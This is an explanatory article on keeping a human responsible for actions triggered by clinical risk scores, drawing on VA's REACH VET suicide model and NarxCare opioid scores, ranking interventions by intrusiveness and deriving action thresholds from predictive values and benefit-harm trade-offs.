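# Human-in-the-loop design for clinical risk scores: keeping a person responsible for intrusive and coercive actions

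## The principle and where it comes from

Health systems use software to compute risk scores from patients' records. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely an event, such as a suicide attempt or a missed appointment, is within a set period. In a human-in-the-loop design, nothing happens to the patient until a person acts. This matters most where a score could lead to an unexpected phone call about suicide, a visit from the police or detention in a hospital.

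A patient with a high suicide risk score cancels tomorrow's appointment with a psychiatrist. The patient may just have a sick child, or may have given up on treatment. Software can match the score to the cancellation within a second, and someone or something then has to respond. A nurse could call the patient. The software could also send a message by itself or, with the right connection, give the patient's address to the police.

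Greg Simon, a psychiatrist and researcher at the US health system Kaiser Permanente, wrote *Suicide risk prediction is not a self-driving car* (Simon, 2018) just after helping to build a score of this kind. He expected that alerts would always go to people. A receptionist would notice that a high-risk patient had cancelled, a nurse would call one who had missed a visit, and a clinician would learn before a visit that the patient probably needed a fuller assessment. A score alone would not be enough to trigger any automated clinical action, especially one that "might be intrusive or coercive". When colleagues asked whether the algorithms were accurate enough to replace clinicians' judgement, he said no, but they were accurate enough to direct clinicians' attention.

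Simon's comparison was with the blind-spot warning in his new car. A light on the outside mirror comes on when another vehicle is in the driver's blind spot, and if the driver starts to merge anyway, the light blinks and a bell chimes. The light sometimes comes on for an empty lane or stays dark when a car is there, but the system is not subject to distraction, as a driver is. It has no control over the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake. Simon looks behind him and then decides whether to change lanes.

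The comparison is good up to a point. A driver who turns to look can tell within a second whether another car is there, and looking does not affect that car. A nurse who calls a patient cannot find out whether that patient will attempt suicide in the next three months, and the call itself affects the patient. Simon, who helped build the score, was also describing what he expected to happen. A health system that buys or copies such a score can connect it to any action it chooses, so the principle holds only where someone designs the follow-up to respect it.

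### From record to action

The risk score in Simon's own model comes from patterns in past health records. According to *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data*, he and his colleagues used the records of 2,960,929 patients aged 13 or over in seven health systems, who made 19,961,059 visits between January 2009 and June 2015. They found 24,133 suicide attempts and 1,240 suicide deaths in the 90 days after a visit. They then looked for associations between those outcomes and information from up to five years of earlier records: age, sex, neighbourhood income, diagnoses, past attempts and injuries, emergency visits, and psychiatric drugs.

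Their method was logistic regression. Each item in the record, x, gets a weight, b, and the formula turns the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^-(b_0 + b_1·x_1 + … + b_n·x_n))

A computer picks the weights that best fit what happened to past patients. Simon's group added a penalty on large weights, known as the lasso, which drops uninformative items by pushing their weights to exactly zero. In an invented example, a patient whose items add up to −6 has a probability of about 0.25%. If a recent suicide attempt carries a weight of 2, the sum rises to −4 and the probability to about 1.8%, which is roughly seven times higher but still leaves a more than 98% chance that the event won't happen.

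The score by itself changes nothing for the patient. Someone in the health system has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software flags a patient and sends a staff member an alert. That person may then take a human-delivered action, a step that a named person decides on and carries out, such as a phone call. Once someone has set the threshold, software can do everything from reading the record to sending the alert unattended, and Simon had no objection to that. His principle concerns what happens between the alert and the action.

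### The chain at work: REACH VET

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health care arm of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), says it was the first health system to use suicide prediction to support clinical care. Its programme, REACH VET, has run nationally since 2017. The fullest account of the procedure is *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

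Each month, VHA staff run the model on the records of veterans who have used VHA care in the past two years. The version that GAO reviewed used 61 variables, including past suicide attempts and mental health diagnoses. It was a logistic regression that estimated each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days, as Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris explain in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* (2025). The software lists the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each medical centre. In 2021 that was about 6,800 people a month nationally, and at the seven centres GAO studied, the lists for June of that year held between 16 and 46 names. Ranking within each centre keeps the workload predictable, but a score high enough for the list at one centre may be too low at another.

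People carry out every step from here. Every centre's director must appoint a REACH VET coordinator, who opens the list on an internal dashboard. Within a week, the coordinator should find a suitable clinician for each new name, notify that clinician and document the notification. Veterans already in mental health care are assigned to their mental health provider. Primary care or mental health staff take the others. The clinician then has a week to check the veteran's record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments that nobody followed up, and to contact the veteran. The calls have no script. In Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), Matthew Miller, VA's director of suicide prevention, said the clinician tells the veteran about the elevated risk, offers resources and asks what the veteran thinks would help.

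REACH VET fits Simon's principle less neatly than VA's descriptions suggest. The first time the model identifies a veteran, VHA guidance requires the clinician to make contact, though the clinician chooses what to say and offer. The clinician can decide whether to make contact only if the model identifies the veteran again in a later month. This happens often. GAO found that 72% of identifications between February 2017 and June 2021 were of veterans whom the model had identified more than once. Evan Carey, acting director of VA's AI institute, described both situations in his testimony in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said that after a flag, a person either reaches out to the veteran or first reviews the information and decides whether outreach is necessary.

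When a veteran is first flagged, the score triggers a call because a rule requires a person to make one. VHA can defend this rule because the required step is only a conversation, which the veteran is free to end. That defence would not apply to a rule that required sending the police.

VHA began using an updated model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025, as VA's John McCarthy notes in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. Its developers used data on more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019, 650 predictors, and ensemble methods, which combine the results of several models, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. The new risk factors include military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, as Nextgov reported in *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025). VA also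 removed race and ethnicity from the model. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* traces the revision to a 2024 investigation by The Fuller Project, which found that the old model treated being a white man as a stronger sign of risk than factors that mainly affect women.

The update changed only the score. Coordinators still work from a dashboard, and clinicians still make contact. VA's stated position is also unchanged. As Smith reported in *VA Lists Suicide Prevention, EHR Applications in AI Inventory* (2026), the department says that its AI tools serve only as support and that its staff remain responsible for clinical decisions.

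### Intrusive and coercive actions

Simon left "intrusive" and "coercive" undefined, and the difference between them matters for everything that can follow a score.

An intrusive action is a step that enters a patient's private life without the patient having asked for it. An unexpected call about suicide is intrusive even when the caller is kind, because the person who answers learns that somebody has gone through their records and drawn a conclusion about their risk of suicide. David Shulkin, who headed VA in REACH VET's first year, told Government Executive that veterans would ask, "How did you know that this was the worst time of my life?" He told this as a success story, but another veteran might ask the same question as a complaint. Simon's own example of a nurse who calls after a missed visit is also intrusive, so his principle must allow intrusion as long as a person is responsible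 for it.

A coercive action is a step taken against the patient's will or backed by force or threat. The law usually regulates formal coercion, such as involuntary hospitalisation, seclusion, physical restraint and medication over the patient's objection (*Digital Technologies and Coercion in Psychiatry*, 2021). Informal coercion is pressure that staff apply without a legal order. It has no generally accepted definition, and the law mostly does not regulate it (*Voluntary in quotation marks*).

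Psychiatric researchers often use Szmukler and Appelbaum's ladder of pressures. *Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment* (Hotzy and Jaeger, 2016) lists its rungs as persuasion, interpersonal leverage, inducement, threat and compulsory treatment. A nurse on the phone to the patient who cancelled could use the first four in five minutes. She explains why the visit matters (persuasion), says how upset she will be if he stays away (leverage), and offers to arrange a lift if he agrees to come (inducement). Then she tells him that she will have to call the police if he refuses, a threat that makes the call coercive even though nobody has signed an order.

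People disagree about where on the ladder coercion starts. Pelto-Piri, Kjellin, Hylén and colleagues (2019), in *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry*, asked groups of staff about the categories, and some staff would not count persuasion as coercion. The staff saw no problem in small inducements such as a coffee or an extra cigarette, but thought using support or treatment as an inducement was very problematic. It is sensible to draw the line there. A patient who turns down a lift is no worse off than before, but one who must attend to keep a prescription is being threatened, even if the nurse words it as an offer.

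Patients can feel coerced without an explicit threat. In the studies gathered in *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care*, patients who believed that refusing treatment would bring involuntary admission or the police tended to feel more coerced. In a 1990 British survey cited in *Digital Technologies and Coercion in Psychiatry*, 183 of 412 patients with a history of voluntary psychiatric admission (44%) did not believe that their admission had been genuinely voluntary. VA stresses that the outreach from its tools is voluntary, and formally it is, but whether it feels voluntary to a veteran who has just been told of an "elevated risk for suicide" depends a good deal on the caller.

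### Acting first or stepping in afterwards

Two very different designs let a health system truthfully say that a human is involved. In a human-in-the-loop design, the process stops at the alert until a person acts. In what engineers often call a human-on-the-loop design, the software acts by itself and a person can only halt or undo what it has started. Simon's warning light is an example of the first. Automatic emergency braking is closer to the second, because it needs no decision from the driver.

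Suppose the patient cancels and nobody looks at the screen for an hour. If the system waits for a nurse, nothing has happened, and the patient may have gone without a call he needed. If the system requests a welfare check (a visit, often by police, to see whether a person is safe) and relies on the nurse to cancel it, officers may already be at his door.

When a risk score depends on a person to act on it, some patients may not be contacted, as happened early in REACH VET. The model produced the names on time throughout, but in March 2017, soon after the national launch, clinicians attempted outreach to only 43% of the veterans on the lists. By September 2021 that had risen to 99%, according to McCarthy's figures.

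A person can also have the final say over an action and still defer to the score. *Digital Technologies and Coercion in Psychiatry* describes a composite case, drawn from clinical experience, of an 18-year-old held in hospital after he threatened suicide while drunk. Once sober, he denies any suicidal thoughts. His psychiatrist speaks with his girlfriend, writes a safety plan with him, books follow-up care and prepares to discharge him. Then she enters his details into an online risk tool, which returns a 20% probability of suicide within a year. She does not know how the tool works, but 20% seems high to her, so she keeps him on the hold until a commitment hearing. An automatic rule would have had the same result. The review also cites surveys of 68 mental health clinicians, nearly half of whom said that a suicide risk flag would lead them to require the patient to go to an emergency department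 or inpatient unit. For coercive actions, therefore, the principle has to require clinician authority, which means that only a qualified clinician who has assessed the patient may start the action, and the assessment must supply the grounds for it.

Three reasons support keeping a person in this position. First, scores are often wrong. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the original model predicted suicide deaths poorly. Second, coercion does harm, including to patients' quality of life, as *Is the continuum of coercion in psychiatry really a continuum?* notes. Many of the patients whose interviews HealthITAnalytics reported on feared that a risk flag would lead to coercion. Third, someone must answer for the act, and clinicians know it is likely to be them. Those in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*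 worried about their personal liability and wanted clear procedures for patients they could not reach.

A better model would weaken only the first of these reasons. Simon expected prediction to improve but still doubted that it would ever replace the person making the decision. That position makes sense only if harm and responsibility still matter however accurate the score becomes.

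## Ranking actions by intrusiveness and deciding who may authorise each

A health system that requires a person to act on a risk score must also decide who may take which actions. A receptionist can reasonably send a reminder, for example, but not order a detention. The health system therefore needs a list of every action that could follow a high score, ranked by how much it intrudes on the patient's life, with the job title of the person who may authorise it.

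*Data Science Approaches to Assess Suicide Risk*, Simon's slides for a 2022 workshop at the US National Academies, lists eight actions that a social media company could take using an algorithm that identifies risk. The mildest is to add or remove content for a whole group of users. The company could also send individuals information about mental health services, contact them by text or live chat, or alert a school, a health system or a crisis line. The last two actions are alerts to the police, one to stop the person from buying a gun and the other to prompt a welfare check. Simon worried about sharing private information without consent, intrusive or coercive interventions, and wider disparities between groups. His next slide repeated these word for word as the concerns of health systems.

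A clinic can build its own list by asking, for each place the score appears, what someone who saw it there might do, including things nobody intended. A suicide score on a nurse's worklist could lead to a phone call, while the same score on the front page of the patient's record could lead a doctor in another department to withhold a painkiller.

The table below ranks seven actions for an imagined outpatient mental health clinic that scores patients' risk of attempting suicide in the next 90 days. The law on the last three differs from place to place, so a real clinic would need legal advice on them.

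| Action | Who may start it | What that person must know beyond the score | What the patient already knows | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note on a nurse's worklist | Software | Nothing | The clinic computes risk scores from records | Delete the note |
| Appointment reminder | Software | Nothing beyond the date and the patient's contact preferences | Reminders will come, and how to stop them | Stop further reminders; nobody can recall one already sent |
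| Phone call | Nurse | Recent notes, and which number is private | Staff may call between visits, and the patient may refuse calls | End the call and record the patient's wishes |
| Clinical assessment | Clinician, with the patient's agreement | The patient's own account of how things are | What the assessment is for, and that it is voluntary | Stop, and correct any errors in the record |
| Contact with family | Treating clinician | The patient's permission, or signs of serious and immediate danger; whether this relative is safe to call | Whom the clinic would contact, and when it would do so without permission | Impossible once the relative knows |
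| Welfare check | Senior clinician, after staff have tried to reach the patient | Signs of danger now, from the patient or someone in touch with the patient | The clinic may request a check in an emergency | Cancel before the officers arrive |
| Detention | Clinician with the legal power to detain, who has assessed the patient | Findings that meet the legal test without the score | The grounds, and how to appeal | Release the patient; the lost time and the record remain |

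The score matters less as the actions in the table become more intrusive. It is the only reason for adding a note to the worklist. It plays no part in the last row, detention, because that requires a clinician's authority. Contacting family uses no force, but it ranks as more intrusive than an assessment because the disclosure cannot be undone.

According to the National Academies' *Workshop Overview* (2022), Simon distinguished detecting something that is happening now from predicting something that is likely to happen later. This distinction explains the jump between the phone call and the welfare check. The clinic's score is a prediction. The danger might come in the eleventh week or never, so sending the police this afternoon makes little sense. Somebody has to detect an emergency first, for instance from a message the patient sent or a call from a worried sister.

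Gentler steps can make coercion unnecessary, even in an emergency. Richard McKeon, of the US agency for mental health and substance use services, told the workshop about a study of crisis lines. For about a third of callers at imminent risk, the call taker could lower the risk until no rescue seemed necessary. Another third accepted emergency help voluntarily, and the remaining third received an involuntary intervention. These people had chosen to call, so patients who never asked for a call may cooperate less.

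### Simon's four questions

On his last slide, Simon asked four questions about "any specific notification or action": how much validation people should expect of the algorithm, how much transparency about the process or individual data, what consent or notification, and who should monitor the benefits and harms. He left them open. They need separate answers for each action in the table, because a score can be good enough for one action and useless for another.

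The clinic needs evidence that patients with high scores attempt suicide more often than other patients before it uses the score for the worklist. To justify the phone calls, it would also need to know that calls help, since they may do no good even if the score identifies the right people. No validation of the score would be enough to justify detention.

The clinic can send every patient a letter explaining that it computes risk scores. Telling a patient that her score is among the highest in the clinic could frighten her, so that should happen in a conversation with someone who can answer her questions. Once a nurse calls a patient because of her score, it is hard to justify hiding the reason. The patient will probably ask why the clinic is calling, and the nurse should be ready to answer honestly.

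Consent also changes as the actions in the table become more intrusive. Patients can agree to reminders on a form and can name a relative whom the clinic may contact. Almost by definition, nobody consents to a coercive action, so the clinic owes patients advance notice of when it would act against their will and a way to challenge the decision.

The fourth question is the easiest to neglect because the team that bought the score has an incentive to focus on the patients it helped. Someone outside that team should count complaints, calls that reached the wrong person and flagged patients who were detained, and break the figures down by group. Rayid Ghani, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the workshop that even with a fair score, a system whose outreach consists of phone calls in English will be unfair to people who have no phone or speak no English.

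### Soft touch and firm hand

Mason Marks, a law professor who spoke at the same workshop, offered a simpler rule in *Medical Versus Social AI Based Suicide Prediction*. Marks recommended linking predictions only to "soft touch" interventions, such as referring someone to mental health services, and avoiding "firm hand" ones, such as sending the police for a welfare check. Marks also argued that nobody should use a prediction algorithm until there is a safe and effective intervention for it to trigger.

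The slides have "only" where the National Academies' account of the talk has "primarily". "Primarily" would allow some firm-hand actions to follow from a score without specifying which. "Only" is the better version if the rule covers just what the score itself may start, because a clinician can still take firm-hand action when a flagged patient turns out to be in real danger. Suppose the score prompts a call, and the patient tells the nurse that he has a plan for tonight. A clinician then acts on what he said, which would justify the same action if he had called the clinic himself.

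Marks urged caution for social media companies as well as hospitals. Toomey disagreed about the companies, and in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy* called it "misguided and alarmist" to regulate Facebook's suicide prediction algorithm in the same way as medicine. Strict limits do harm if they keep help from people who would have welcomed it, but the soft-touch rule mostly avoids this harm because it still allows every offer of help.

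A harder problem is that soft steps can also do harm. Suppose the nurse calls a flagged patient at home and his mother answers. The nurse says she is calling from the suicide prevention team and asks him to ring back. She has forced nobody to do anything, so her call counts as a soft touch under Marks's rule, but his mother now knows something he may have hidden from her for years. This is Simon's first concern, private information shared without consent, and ranking actions by force alone doesn't account for it. The nurse should check whom she is speaking to before she says anything about health, and should leave no details in a message. Even the clinic's name can reveal too much in some families, so the table requires her to know which number is private.

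The receptionist in Simon's 2018 example can notice a high-risk patient's cancellation only if her screen shows her something. But she doesn't need to see the score, and in a small town she may be the patient's neighbour. When the patient cancels, the screen can display an instruction to pass the call to a nurse before offering a new date. If that instruction appears only for patients with high suicide scores, she will soon work out what it means, so the clinic should also use it for other reasons, such as a change of medication or an overdue blood test.

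Not every clinician needs to see the score either. An emergency doctor who sees a suicide warning before seeing the patient may attribute the patient's confusion to mental illness and miss an infection. The imagined clinic could show the score only to the nurses who work through the list and the clinicians who treat the patient, log who opens it, and give everyone else the instructions they need without the score.

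### Loss of care

So far the ranking has measured what staff do to a patient, but a score can also lead them to withhold something. The harm this causes is loss of care. For example, a clinician might refuse a prescription, or a clinic might double-book an appointment slot because it expects the patient not to come. These actions may involve no call, visit or threat, so they would rank near the bottom of a scale of force, beside the reminder. Marks's rule gives no clear answer about them, because a refusal involves no touch.

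Ghani's method for choosing between kinds of unfairness starts by asking whether an action is punitive, meaning that it could hurt the person, or assistive, meaning that it will help. With a punitive action, the main concern is to avoid taking it against people who never needed it. Leaving someone out is the worse error when the action is assistive. A call offering an earlier appointment is assistive, so the clinic can accept some false positives, meaning flagged patients who would never have had the event. Refusing a drug is punitive in Ghani's sense even when the doctor means well, and each false positive leaves a patient in pain for no reason.

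The same score can lead to both kinds of action. After a patient gets a high suicide score, a nurse might offer her an extra appointment, and a week later a doctor might refuse to prescribe her painkillers for fear that she will overdose. The clinic has to list both actions, even though no one planned the second.

### Opioid risk scores

The clearest reports of patients losing care come from opioid prescribing in the United States. State prescription drug monitoring programmes (PDMPs) keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. NarxCare, a platform made by Bamboo Health, turns those records into scores for prescribers and pharmacists. More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use it, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*.

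A doctor who opens a patient's report sees the prescription history and several scores between 000 and 999. Three Narx Scores rank the patient's use of narcotics, sedatives and stimulants against that of other people in the state's database. The Overdose Risk Score comes from a logistic regression with ten inputs. These include the number of prescribers, the number of pharmacies and the dose (Medical Xpress, 2023). About 90% of patients score below 400. According to *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026), the data behind the model cover more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who died of unintentional overdoses, and 500,000 patients with controlled prescriptions who did not.

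Inputs like these can give a high score to someone who has done nothing wrong. Kate Nicholson, who directs the National Pain Advocacy Center, pointed out in *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025) that a patient of a group practice can appear to have many prescribers. People with complex illnesses who see several specialists have the same problem.

The journalist Maia Szalavitz reported on some of the consequences in Wired in 2021, and she recalls two cases in an article held by the AI Incident Database. In the first, a hospital stopped a woman's opioids because of a high score, and her gynaecologist then dismissed her for the same reason, in the middle of treatment for painful endometriosis. She had no drug problem, but her two rescue dogs' prescriptions were under her name, which apparently made her look like someone collecting drugs from several doctors. In the second, pharmacies responded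 to a man's high score, a warning about overdose, by repeatedly rejecting his prescription for addiction medication. That treatment lowers the risk of overdose, so the rejections made an overdose more likely.

In other accounts, the score's role is less certain. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, a patient named Amirault was convinced that her scores had counted against her, but nobody had mentioned a score when doctors refused her Percocet in the past. Doctors also refuse opioids for reasons unrelated to software. In *Pain patients caught in the crossfire of US opioid policies, experts say*, Olinger (2026) reported that doctors and advocates complained that government rules were leaving some people with chronic pain without relief. The individual cases show that a patient can lose care because of a score, but not how often this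 happens.

Bamboo Health replies that NarxCare only informs providers, who make the decision. It says that nobody should use the scores as the "sole justification" for giving or refusing a drug, and that the Overdose Risk Score does not predict whether a patient will overdose. In 2021 Rob Cohen, then the company's president, described the score thresholds as a prompt to look further into the patient's history. Simon gave his own score a very similar role, and on paper NarxCare is a human-in-the-loop design.

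In practice, the "sole justification" rule protects patients less than it seems to, because a doctor can obey it and still give the score nine-tenths of the weight. *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* notes that even when a doctor does prescribe for a high-scoring patient, the pharmacy or the insurer can still refuse, and a pharmacist may know little about the patient beyond what is on the screen. Doctors also have reason to fear overriding a high score, since doing so carries a personal risk that refusing the prescription usually doesn't. The law review article *Dosing Discrimination* describes police searches of PDMP data for doctors who seem to prescribe too much, and argues that the scores push clinicians to taper patients' drugs or stop them.

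Patients can't easily object. They can't open NarxCare, although they can request their PDMP data from the state and ask the state to correct errors. The woman with the dogs could have had her record corrected this way, but only if someone had told her that a score was the problem. Each state, not the company, also decides whether the police can look at the data.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed, and Simon's first question helps to interpret it. A 2021 study of nearly 1,500 patients in Ohio and Indiana found that the scores were 86.5% accurate in identifying people at low risk of opioid misuse, and described them as a useful initial screening tool. This supports looking more closely at patients not identified as low risk, but not refusing them treatment. For refusal, the important figure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the predicted event.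 The company's documentation put this at 75%, but when Wang and colleagues rebuilt the model from its published description and ran it on two large datasets, they got between 1% and 32%.

Those figures should be read cautiously because Wang's group had no overdose deaths to predict and instead used opioid-related diagnoses in one dataset and the start of addiction medication in the other. The group showed that outsiders can't reproduce the company's figure from what it has published, but did not claim that NarxCare's scores are wrong. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'* reported that a competing score, made by the medical records company Epic, flagged only 185 of 2,362 patients who had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. Doctors who refused opioids to everyone it flagged would still have missed 92% of these patients.

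US regulators have so far not acted against NarxCare. In 2023 a nonprofit asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to recall it as a misbranded medical device. According to Inside Health Policy, the FDA refused because it does not take enforcement action in response to such petitions, but it said it would investigate. In spring 2025 The Doctor Patient Forum, a group for people with pain, petitioned the agency to decide whether NarxCare is a medical device and to make companies disclose their algorithms. The petition had drawn more than 1,000 comments by May. In February 2026 Wang and colleagues still described NarxCare as outside the FDA's review, even though the agency's guidance treats software that produces a risk score for a disease as a device.

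Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) reported Bamboo Health's argument that NarxCare should be exempt from FDA regulation because it makes no clinical recommendations and only helps providers decide. By this argument, the company need not prove its score to a regulator because a human makes the decision. If the doctor then trusts the score because it comes from an official-looking state system, neither the regulator nor the doctor has checked it.

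Newer products combine risk scores with tools for withdrawing care. In June 2026, cliexa (2026) announced a platform with its partner OpiSafe that combines a prediction of opioid use disorder with tools for tapering patients off opioids and referring them to treatment. The clinician still decides, but showing a tapering plan next to a high score makes tapering the easy choice.

The imagined clinic should therefore give "refuse or reduce a drug" its own row, at the same level as contact with family. Only the prescriber may do it, and only after talking to the patient and checking the entries behind the score. The prescriber must tell the patient that a score played a part. The patient also needs a second opinion within days, because restoring the prescription a month later won't undo a month of pain or withdrawal.

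### Whether a harmless step can run by itself

In the table, software may send reminders without anyone's approval. Some people would automate every step that seems harmless, and technology companies already do this on a large scale. Google shows hotline numbers when a search suggests that the user is in crisis, and it recognises such searches in 75 languages. Koko, a nonprofit that works with social networks, can place a note in the search results asking whether the user needs someone to talk to. Staff could not read all those searches, and a note that arrived the next day would be useless to most people who needed it. Automated offers can also have some effect. In a trial that Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described at the National Academies workshop, users who received an extra online exercise were 23% more likely to use the crisis services on offer.

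A clinic could argue that human approval of small steps is often a formality. A nurse who has to press "send" on 300 reminders a day isn't judging any of them, and the reminders stop when she is off sick.

One argument against automated messages is that patients don't expect a message prompted by a clinic's score, whereas Google and Koko respond to words the user has just typed. A text offering crisis support can also reveal what the clinic suspects to the patient and anyone else who picks up the phone. The patient may reply, and Morris noted that a message to a mental health provider can go unread for 12, 24 or even 48 hours. If the clinic's text invited the reply, such a delay could be worse than not sending the text at all. Simon's 2018 principle was stricter than the table because it ruled out any automated clinical action.

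Both sides have a point, and which one applies depends mostly on the wording of the message. A step can be automated if the clinic would be content to send the same words to every patient and someone reads the replies. A second reminder the day before a visit passes this test because it reveals nothing and a false positive means only one unnecessary text. A message that says "We are worried about you" fails and needs a nurse. The test doesn't cover messages the clinic stops sending. If the software drops reminders for patients with low scores to save money, some of them will miss visits they would have kept, without anyone having decided to let that happen.

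## Setting a threshold for each action

In the imagined clinic, each action needs its own threshold for the patient's score, because a mistaken detention does the patient far more harm than a mistaken phone call from a nurse. Suicide is so rare that even with a good score, clinicians can seldom be certain enough to justify detention.

### Why most flags are false

The software's sensitivity is the share of patients it flags among those who go on to have the event, and its specificity is the share it leaves unflagged among those who don't. A nurse can't tell from either figure how likely the event is for the flagged patient she is about to call. She needs the positive predictive value, which also depends on how common the event is.

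Suppose the clinic's software flags 50% of the patients who will attempt suicide and 5% of those who won't. Its sensitivity is 50% and its specificity is 95%. Dividing 50% by 5% gives the positive likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly a flag points towards the event:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.50 / 0.05 = 10

Bayes' rule turns this ratio into a predictive value. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

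odds after the flag = odds before the flag × LR+

If 2% of patients have the event, the odds before the flag are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 0.204 after the flag, which is a probability of 0.204 / 1.204, or 16.9%. About five in six flagged patients will not have the event.

The table applies the same software to 100,000 people in each of three situations.

| Event within a year | How common it is | Flagged, and has the event | Flagged, but does not | Positive predictive value |
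|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 1,000 | 4,900 | 16.9% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 8,000 | 4,200 | 65.6% |

The software is equally good in every row. The number of false positives hardly changes, while the number of correct flags rises from 5 to 8,000.

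In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) used these situations to show what existing algorithms could achieve. They pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 suicides and episodes of self-harm. The pooled likelihood ratios fell between 6.5 and 9.9, so a ratio of 10 slightly overstates the algorithms' accuracy. At that ratio, they got the same predictive values as in the table (0.1%, 17% and 66%).

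The evidence behind these ratios is weak because only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. Case-control studies, in which researchers select patients with and without the event, tend to overstate accuracy. Pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in these studies, against 46% in cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients. For suicide, the algorithms in cohort studies identified 45% of the people who died.

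A model can rank patients well and still produce mostly false flags. Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts After Implementation of Risk-Prediction*, tested Simon's model on mental health visits at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Given one visit that preceded a suicide attempt and one that didn't, the model would score the first higher about 82% of the time. Yet at a threshold that flagged the top 5% of scores, only 6.4% of flagged visits preceded an attempt (the positive predictive value). The 82% doesn't reflect how few visits precede an attempt, because each comparison uses one visit of each kind.

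The 66% in the last row of the table is the chance of any repeat self-harm within a year, but a hospital deciding whether to detain someone usually needs to know the risk over the next few days. Self-harm is rarer over shorter periods, so the predictive value is lower. Spittal's group gives the example of patients leaving a psychiatric hospital, of whom 6.5% harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, about twice what the studies achieved, the predictive value would fall from 58% over a year to 30% over four weeks.

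### If every flag led to detention

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, counted the false positives of the original REACH VET model. They calculated scores for about 6.3 million patients in each of five months of 2018 and checked their outcomes over the next 30 days. In an average month, the model flagged 6,276 patients, of whom 3.4 died by suicide (0.054%) and about 325 attempted or died by suicide (5.2%).

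Patients the model flagged were 19 times as likely as the others to die by suicide, and 170 times as likely to attempt suicide or die. But only 179 of the 6.3 million patients died by suicide in an average month, so even if the list of 6,276 names had included all of them, about 97% of the people on it would not have died by suicide that month.

If VHA sent every flagged patient to a locked ward for 30 days, each month it would detain about 5,950 people who were not going to attempt suicide in that time, or 18 for each one who was. It would detain more than 1,800 people for each one who would otherwise have died. It would also do nothing to prevent the 85.5% of attempts and deaths that occur among unflagged patients.

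The other 325 detained patients were true positives, so the danger was real, but detention was not necessarily the right response. Some of them would have accepted help voluntarily, and others might have attempted suicide on the ward or soon after leaving it.

REACH VET was already running in 2018, so its outreach may have prevented some attempts and made the model look less accurate than it was. Harris and colleagues think this effect was small, because an evaluation of the programme found only a 5% reduction in documented attempts and no effect on suicide deaths. Adding back 5% of the attempts would raise the predictive value from 5.2% to about 5.4%.

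### Deriving a threshold from benefit and harm

A 5.2% chance of an attempt is far too low to justify detention, but it may be high enough to justify a phone call. To decide, the clinic needs to compare the benefit of acting on a correct flag with the harm to the patient of acting on a wrong one.

Let p be the probability that a patient will have the event. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true positive, and H the harm of acting on a false one. Each is a difference between acting and not acting: B for a patient who would have had the event, H for a patient who wouldn't. On average, acting gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H, so it is worthwhile when

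p × B > (1 − p) × H

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (B + H) > H, and therefore

p > H / (B + H)

The threshold is 50% if a mistaken action does as much harm as a correct one does good, and 2% if the benefit is 49 times the harm. Doctors call this Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. Statisticians derive the same threshold by giving a value to each of the four combinations of action and outcome, as *Tailored Bayes* does.

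To apply the rule, the clinic has to put numbers on benefits and harms that have no natural unit. The values below are invented, except the 5% for the phone call, which is the fall in attempts from the evaluation of REACH VET, a programme that involves more than one call. Preventing a suicide attempt counts as 1,000 points. The action does the same harm to everyone who receives it, including the patients it helps, so B is the value of the attempts it prevents minus that harm.

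| Action | Share of attempts it prevents | H | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 5% | 1 | 50 − 1 = 49 | 1 / 50 = 2% |
| Welfare check | 20% | 50 | 200 − 50 = 150 | 50 / 200 = 25% |
| Detention | 50% | 300 | 500 − 300 = 200 | 300 / 500 = 60% |

With these values, the average patient on the REACH VET list, whose probability is 5.2%, should get a phone call but not a welfare check, and is far below the threshold for detention. But the rule applies to each patient's own probability, and the last patient on the list has a lower probability than the average. A clinic that checks only the average may call people for whom a call does more harm than good.

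### Whether the action works

B depends on the action as much as on the patient. If the phone call prevented only 1% of attempts, B would fall from 50 points to 10, and the threshold would rise from 2% to 10%. The average patient on the list would no longer qualify for a call, even though the model and the patients are the same.

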